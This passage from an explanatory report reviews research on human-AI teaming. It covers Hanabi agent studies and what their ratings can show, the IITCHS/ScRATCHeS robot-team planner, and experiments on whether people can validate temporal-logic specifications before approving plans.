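| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The third row is evidence against the assumption behind Any-Play. With RandomBot excluded, an agent's success with unfamiliar AI barely predicts how people will rate it.

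Siu and colleagues also claim that an agent's average score with other AI predicts its rating better than its score with people does. For self-play, this holds only when RandomBot is included. Without RandomBot, self-play scores predict ratings less well than scores with people do (0.17 against 0.20). Their other example is cross-play between agents from the same algorithm, at 0.23, but that figure excludes all the rule-based agents, so it describes a different group.

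The off-belief agents, which people liked, also scored higher with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did. The correlation of 0.20 means that the score accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in individual ratings, but across these agents, liking and score were more closely related than that figure suggests.

#### What eight agents can show

The study collected hundreds of ratings, but each behavioral measure has only one average value per agent. Without RandomBot, that leaves seven values per measure, three of them from versions of the same algorithm. The ratings are enough to establish that people liked some agents more than others, but not which of an agent's behaviors was responsible.

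The three off-belief agents had the most varied actions of the seven, and people liked them, so variety of action correlates with liking. Any other trait that set those three agents apart would also correlate with liking. The researchers found that many of their measures were correlated with one another, and the results were unstable when they tried to separate the effects in a single analysis.

The researchers hope to use measures such as action variety as training rewards. Rewarding variety alone would teach an agent to play like RandomBot, which has the most varied actions of all the agents and the lowest rating. The researchers propose a blend of measures, which would avoid this problem, but seven agents are a weak basis for choosing the proportions.

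The measure with the best correlation scored 0.33, but that figure isn't strictly comparable with the rest. The researchers expected people to like a moderate amount of move-to-move coordination, so they fitted a peaked curve to this measure and straight lines to the others. A curve can fit seven points more easily than a line can.

#### The price of a bad discard

Siu and colleagues write that a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards a card it knows it could play "causes" a 9-point drop in the teamwork rating, about a quarter of the scale.

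The figure comes from the slope of the line fitted without RandomBot, which is −903 rating points per unit of frequency, or about 9 points per percentage point. But the seven agents' rates ranged only from about 0 to 0.5 percent. The line drops about 4.5 points over that range, and the rest of the 9-point drop is extrapolated.

RandomBot made these discards on 4.1 percent of its turns, and at that rate the line predicts a drop of 37 points on a 35-point scale. Including RandomBot in the fit changes the slope to −254, so the predicted drop for each percentage point is 2.5 points instead of 9.

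The discards were also too rare to have bothered many people directly. Suppose an agent takes 30 turns in each of three games. At a rate of 0.5 percent, a little over a third of its partners would see at least one such discard, and at 0.1 percent fewer than one in ten would. These rates come from games between AI agents, so people may have seen more. Still, it seems more likely that agents that make these discards are also confusing in other ways. The researchers warn that the rates are clustered near zero.

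Better evidence comes from a button that players could press when their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a discard, 13 percent came after the agent discarded a card that its available information showed was playable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43 percent came after the agent played a card that its information showed would fail. Both mistakes are rare, so they appear to have drawn far more than their share of presses. Most presses after a discard, however, did not involve this kind of mistake.

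A direct experiment would change one behavior in one agent. In 2021 the team suggested adding a filter that blocks obvious mistakes. If people played alongside Other-Play with and without the filter, any difference in their ratings would be due to those mistakes.

### What other teams found

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated the cooperativeness of the person at 4.1, the rule-based agent at 3.7 and the learned agent at 2.4. These ratings resemble the 2021 result, but the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based agent. Agents trained with a single partner tend to do badly with anyone else, so the low rating is weak evidence of how people would rate learned agents trained to play with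 strangers.

Rule-based agents can differ just as much from one another. Fukushima and colleagues analyzed older games that people had played with three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose each hint to prompt a particular action from the person, and the third gave informative hints. When people's next move after a hint was to play a card, the play failed about 8 percent of the time with either of the first two agents and 31 percent of the time with the third, even though the third agent's hints ruled out more possible cards across the whole hand. People did better with hints whose purpose they could guess, and whether an agent was produced by rules or training doesn't reliably indicate whether its hints will have that quality.

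The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, another defense research center, approached the problem by imitating a player. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes Cyclone, which combines written rules with learned weights. It scores each possible move on 12 factors that human players care about. In a simplified two-factor example, a safe discard is worth 0.1 and a successful play is worth 1. For a card that is certainly safe to discard and has a 50 percent chance of being playable, discarding is worth 0.1 and playing is worth 0.5, so Cyclone plays it.

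Kantack recorded 376 of his own decisions and adjusted the weights until the agent matched 64 percent of them. He then trained a second version to score well with this imitation of himself. The second version gave much more weight to its partner's successful plays, and it discarded more readily, so its partner didn't have to. In a contest with 21 people, it averaged 16.5 points, about four more than an off-belief agent.

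That is a strong result for a model of one man's play. But the contest measured scores, not trust, so it doesn't show whether people would also like Cyclone better than the off-belief agents that participants rated highly at Lincoln Laboratory.

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes imitation on a larger scale, using more than 100,000 human games to build humanlike test partners. These partners could replace people in many experiments that measure play, but probably not in those that measure trust. Siu and colleagues point out that agents trained on human games are unlikely to capture how a person changes strategy after losing trust in a partner.

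*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a study with 119 participants. Teams scored higher with an adaptive learned agent than with either of two alternatives, and people trusted the adaptive agent more than they trusted one of the alternatives.

### From a card game to a warship

Ho Chit Siu, the lead author of both Lincoln Laboratory studies, has argued that the experts' dislike of Other-Play matters for missile defense. He said the Navy would give an AI adviser to people who have done the job on ships for 25 years, not to trainees. Those experts may well reject such an agent, as the experts in the game did.

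A crew that has trained together has its own shorthand, much like experienced Hanabi players, and will find an outsider who doesn't know it confusing. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a related pattern among Hanabi players who met as strangers. Agents trained with human data outscored human experts overall, but experts did clearly better when their partner was another expert. The groups were small.

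The comparison with a ship is weak in other respects. A sailor would first ask why a system recommended an action, but Hanabi's rules forbid that question. Participants in 2021 played three games with each agent, and their scores improved as they played, whereas a crew could practice with a system for months. An officer can ignore a bad recommendation, but a Hanabi player can't stop a partner from wasting hints. The 2021 experts were 19 people who rated their own skill at the card game. Siu and colleagues urge caution about applying their results beyond Hanabi.

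Preference also shouldn't be the only goal. A missile-defense crew needs to follow good advice and reject bad advice, and liking the system could make its bad advice harder to reject. The Hanabi studies measured how much people said they trusted an agent, but not whether they relied on it at the right moments. People can also prefer an agent they perform much worse with, as did the participant who scored twice as many points with Other-Play but still wanted SmartBot.

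## Directing robot teams by written requirements, and whether people can check them

A Hanabi player has to guess what a partner will do from the partner's past moves. An operator directing a team of robots can instead write down what the team must achieve, and software can plan from those requirements.

Lincoln Laboratory and Boston University built a system called IITCHS for directing robot teams by written requirements. According to the laboratory's *Inter- and Intra-team Coordination from High-Level Specifications* (2021), the operator enters a list of tasks and requirements, such as where and when a task takes place and how many cameras it needs. The software then assigns the roles, divides the robots into subteams, plans their movements and monitors their progress, so the operator doesn't choose which robot goes where.

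If a robot breaks down or falls behind, its subteam first looks for a new plan. If it can't find one, the next level up tries, and the operator has to step in only if the software can't find a plan at any level. The operator can also change the orders during the mission, and the software then replans. The laboratory reports that IITCHS can handle at least 50 robots with different equipment, and that a new task requires no retraining.

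### From a sentence to a plan

The planning method at the center of IITCHS is ScRATCHeS, which Leahy, Serlin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Scalable and Robust Algorithms for Task-Based Coordination From High-Level Specifications (ScRATCHeS)*. It works from a formal specification, a requirement written in mathematical logic so that a computer can plan from it or check it. The basic unit is a task, which specifies a duration, a kind of place, and how many robots with each capability are needed there.

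Suppose an operator wants two camera boats to hold a harbor zone for ten minutes within the hour. In the notation of ScRATCHeS, this is roughly

$$\Diamond_{[0,50]}\,T,\qquad T=(10\text{ minutes},\ \text{harbor zone},\ \{(\text{camera},\,2)\})$$

The diamond means "at some time in this interval". The interval ends at minute 50 because it limits when the watch begins, and a ten-minute watch that begins at minute 50 ends on the hour.

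The planner divides time into steps. With five-minute steps, the hour has twelve, numbered 0 to 11. Let *n* be the number of camera boats in the zone during a step, and let *s* be a switch that is 1 if the watch begins at that step and 0 if it doesn't. The requirement then becomes

$$n_k\ge 2s_k,\qquad n_{k+1}\ge 2s_k\quad(k=0,\dots,10),\qquad s_0+s_1+\dots+s_{10}\ge 1$$

The sum requires at least one switch to be on. If the switch for step 3 is on, at least two camera boats must be in the zone during steps 3 and 4, a total of ten minutes. If a switch is off, its constraints only require the number of boats to be zero or more, which is always true.

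The planner also needs constraints that stop boats from jumping across the map. If the trip from the dock takes 15 minutes, or three steps, then

$$n_k=n_{k-1}+g_{k-3}-h_k$$

where *g* is the number of camera boats that leave the dock at a step and *h* is the number that leave the zone. A commercial optimizer then looks for whole numbers that satisfy all the constraints at once. One solution sends two boats immediately, and they hold the zone from minute 15 to minute 25.

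The planner can also look for the plan that tolerates the most losses. If the dock has three camera boats, the planner can send all three, and the watch will continue if any one is lost. A boat that carries only sonar would not help, because the requirement is for cameras.

Leahy and colleagues' planner takes longer to find better plans. In simulations with 20 robots and nine regions, it found a workable plan in under a second on average and the most loss-tolerant plan in about three seconds. Requiring it to avoid unnecessary travel as well raised the average to more than two and a half minutes. Adding robots had little effect on planning time, because the planner counts robots of each type and doesn't track them individually. Adding regions slowed it down much more.

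*Fast Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Heterogeneous Teams* (Leahy, Jones and Vasile, 2020) presents a method for larger missions that splits both the formula and the team. Each subteam plans separately, and the plans together satisfy the whole mission. This is much faster, but it can miss plans that the undivided team could carry out. For example, it might miss a plan in which a boat finishes its work with one subteam and then helps another.

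### Tests with real robots

Leahy and colleagues tested ScRATCHeS in a room measuring 6 by 9 meters, with small drones and wheeled robots simulating farm work. It produced a complete plan for ten robots in about 10 seconds. In another demonstration, with seven robots, the researchers withdrew the only drone partway through. The software took 47 seconds to find a new plan, and a ground robot with a camera filled in for the drone. That delay is acceptable for a crop survey but might be too long for boats in a busy shipping channel.

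MIT's *Inter- and Intra-Team Coordination from High-level Specifications (IITCHS)* describes a coordinated mission by four Heron uncrewed surface vehicles on the Charles River in the fall of 2021, after MIT had connected the IITCHS planner to its own boat-control software. The description includes no measurements of how well the mission went.

MIT planned to use nine Herons in 2022. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Coordinating Teams of Autonomous Systems* mentions a plan to test replanning after a robot fails, using more than ten surface and underwater vehicles. Both pages describe the larger trials only as plans, so the indoor demonstration is better evidence that replanning works with real robots.

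### What the guarantee covers

The laboratory's *Trusted Autonomy* page describes a team that develops algorithms "with safety guarantees". For ScRATCHeS, the guarantee is that the optimizer will find a plan that meets the requirement, given enough time, if the planner's model of the world contains one. If none exists, the optimizer usually determines this in less than a second.

The guarantee therefore depends on the model. ScRATCHeS assumes a known map, known equipment on each robot, and a worst-case travel time between neighboring regions. If a current delays a boat beyond that worst case, the boat may miss its deadline even though the plan was correct. The model also treats a camera as usable in thick fog. *Probabilistic coordination of heterogeneous teams from capability temporal logic specifications* (Cai, Leahy and colleagues, 2022) relaxes one assumption by including the chance that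 a robot fails to move from one region to the next.

A robot's actual path can also depart from the plan. During the indoor test with ten robots, some cut across the edges of forbidden regions, by up to 17 centimeters and for up to four seconds, although the high-level plan kept them out. Leahy and colleagues attribute this to the software that turns the plan into detailed paths.

IITCHS adds a safety controller that uses control barrier functions to prevent collisions. These functions limit a robot's commands more tightly as the robot approaches another robot or an obstacle. The controller protects the robots only if their sensors measure positions accurately enough.

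The laboratory's 2021 summary goes too far when it says that unexpected changes "do not prevent the success of the planned task". If the harbor has only two camera boats and one sinks, no plan can put two cameras in the zone.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the operator wrote the right requirement. Suppose she types 60 instead of 50 as the end of the interval because she is thinking "within the hour". The boats could then begin their watch at minute 55 and finish five minutes late, and the software would correctly report success. Checking for this kind of mistake is called validation. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) cites the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in carrying them out.

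### Can people tell what a formula allows?

The ScRATCHeS language is a restricted form of signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for what must hold, and when, along a system's path. A simple STL formula for a robot on a grid might be

$$G_{[0,30]}(d_{\text{red}}>1)\ \wedge\ F_{[0,30]}(d_{\text{goal}}<1)$$

This means that from step 0 to step 30, the robot always stays more than one space away from the red player, and that it reaches the goal at some point in those 30 steps. *G* stands for "globally", *F* for "finally", and each *d* is a distance.

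If the first interval ended at 20 instead of 30, the formula would look almost the same but would allow the robot to run into the red player at step 25 and then reach the goal. To notice this, a reader has to imagine an unwanted path that the formula allows.

Researchers often describe such formulas as interpretable because every symbol has a defined meaning. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic helps people understand a system. Three cited relevant social science, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

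#### The 2023 experiment

Siu, Leahy and Mann then ran a test with 62 adults, including some recruited from formal-methods research groups. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without meeting any of the red players, who never moved. Each case paired a starting position with a specification for blue's movements.

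Participants chose among three answers. The specification could be valid, meaning that every path it allowed would win. It could be invalid because no path could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed a losing path. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best performers could win a $25 bonus.

On average they got 45 percent right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would get about 33 percent. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged about 50 percent.

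People also tended to make the dangerous error of accepting specifications that allowed blue to lose. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications but wrong more often than right about invalid ones, and both differences were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning path, when they needed to consider every path.

Unfamiliar symbols can't explain all of this. The researchers showed people the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. People preferred the text but were not significantly more accurate with it.

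People who rated themselves more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (correlation 0.28). The 13 who rated themselves familiar were highly confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Thirteen people is a small group, but if the pattern holds, asking experts how sure they are will reveal very little about whether they are right.

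#### The 2024 follow-up

Hurley and colleagues tested whether people would do better with active learning, a teaching method that made them work through examples. Fifty-five adults took part, and each main participant judged ten cases in a similar game. The robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player.

The control group answered directly, while the two active-learning groups first had to draw paths on the map. They had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", but only one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, the software checked each path against the specification and rejected those that broke it.

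Overall accuracy was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group averaged 62 percent, the group without feedback 66 percent and the group with feedback 67 percent, but these differences were not significant. Each group had only about 15 people after the researchers excluded those who gave up, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The results are compatible with feedback raising accuracy by around 15 points or lowering it by about 5. The drawing groups spent about twice as long on the task.

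The drawing task could not prove that a specification was valid, because even if all three drawn paths won, a fourth might lose. A single losing path would prove it invalid. In the group without feedback, when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They had understood the rules well enough to follow them but had missed a losing path. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

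It is tempting to read the rise from 45 to 65 percent as progress, but the two tests differed too much for that.

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Answer options | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols in each specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |

A person who recognized that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit in 2023, but would have been marked correct in 2024. The later specifications were longer, which should have made them harder, and the excluded participants might have lowered the average. The bias toward accepting specifications also didn't clearly reappear, since a specification's validity did not significantly predict whether people answered correctly.

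### Would operators ever read the logic?

Operators might never see a formula, since they enter tasks in IITCHS and a language model could translate ordinary English into logic for them. Someone would still have to check the translation, and the 2023 results suggest that turning the formula back into English isn't enough.

The objection applies more strongly to the way the experiments presented the rules. The English version followed the formula piece by piece, so readers still had to work out which paths it allowed. Neither experiment gave people examples of allowed paths as they judged each case.

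*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool from Brown University that takes this approach. A user describes a requirement in English, and the tool gathers several candidate formulas, usually from a language model. It then computes scenarios that some candidates allow and others rule out, and asks the user to accept or reject each scenario. The answers count as votes for or against the candidates, and two votes against a formula normally eliminate it.

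One test problem concerned a panel of colored lights. The rule was that whenever the red light is on, the blue light must be on then or later. One candidate formula applied this rule at every moment, and another applied it only at the first moment. Suppose the red light is off at first and comes on a moment later, but the blue light never comes on. The second formula allows this sequence, but a person can see that the sequence breaks the rule without having to read any logic.

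Prasad and colleagues gave three such problems to 50 crowdworkers, who were not expected to know the logic involved. The crowdworkers reached the right formula 56 percent of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in that logic scored 43 and 44 percent on the same problems. But the trained people had to write a formula themselves, while the crowdworkers chose among candidates that always included a correct one. Most of the crowdworkers' advantage also came from one problem.

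The same researchers' work on text-search patterns provides better evidence that scenarios help. Different groups tackled the same problems from the same lists of candidate patterns. On one problem, 22 percent of people who read the list picked the right pattern, compared with 60 to 72 percent of those who judged examples. On another, where every candidate was wrong, 26 percent of the readers got this right, compared with 66 to 70 percent of those who judged examples. On a third, examples made no significant difference.

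PICK's results don't necessarily apply to robots. The lights problems used linear temporal logic, which covers the order of events but not clock times or distances. If every candidate formula contains the same mistake, the scenarios that distinguish the candidates may never expose it. A score of 56 percent is also still too low for important tasks.

Hurley and colleagues suggest a related approach for STL, which can measure how narrowly a path satisfies a formula. Software could use this measure to find varied paths that barely satisfy the formula and show them to the reviewer. In the harbor example, it might show a watch that begins at the last permitted minute, and the operator who typed 60 would see her boats finishing late.

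### What this means for a human approval step

Designers often require a person to approve a machine's plan before the machine carries it out. Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and an approval step is one way a designer might try to meet that requirement. The experiments did not test weapons, military operators or real robots, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply their error rates to practice. An experienced operator would know the system better than a volunteer does and have more to lose from a mistake.

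Still, if reviewers are biased toward acceptance, their approval could be little evidence that a requirement is sound. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of 100 requirements are flawed, and that a reviewer approves 80 percent of the sound ones and 70 percent of the flawed ones. She approves 72 sound requirements and 7 flawed ones, so the flawed share falls only from 10 percent to about 9 percent. An organization could test whether its own reviewers do better by slipping requirements with known flaws into their work during training.

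Approving one plan would be easier for a person. The harbor operator can see on a map that two boats will leave now and hold the zone from minute 15 to minute 25, without having to consider every other plan that her requirement would allow.

However, this works only until a boat breaks down and IITCHS replans. The boats then follow a plan she has never seen, and her approval covers it only if she also approved the requirement behind it. She could review each new plan, but the boats would then have to wait for her answer as well as for the plan.
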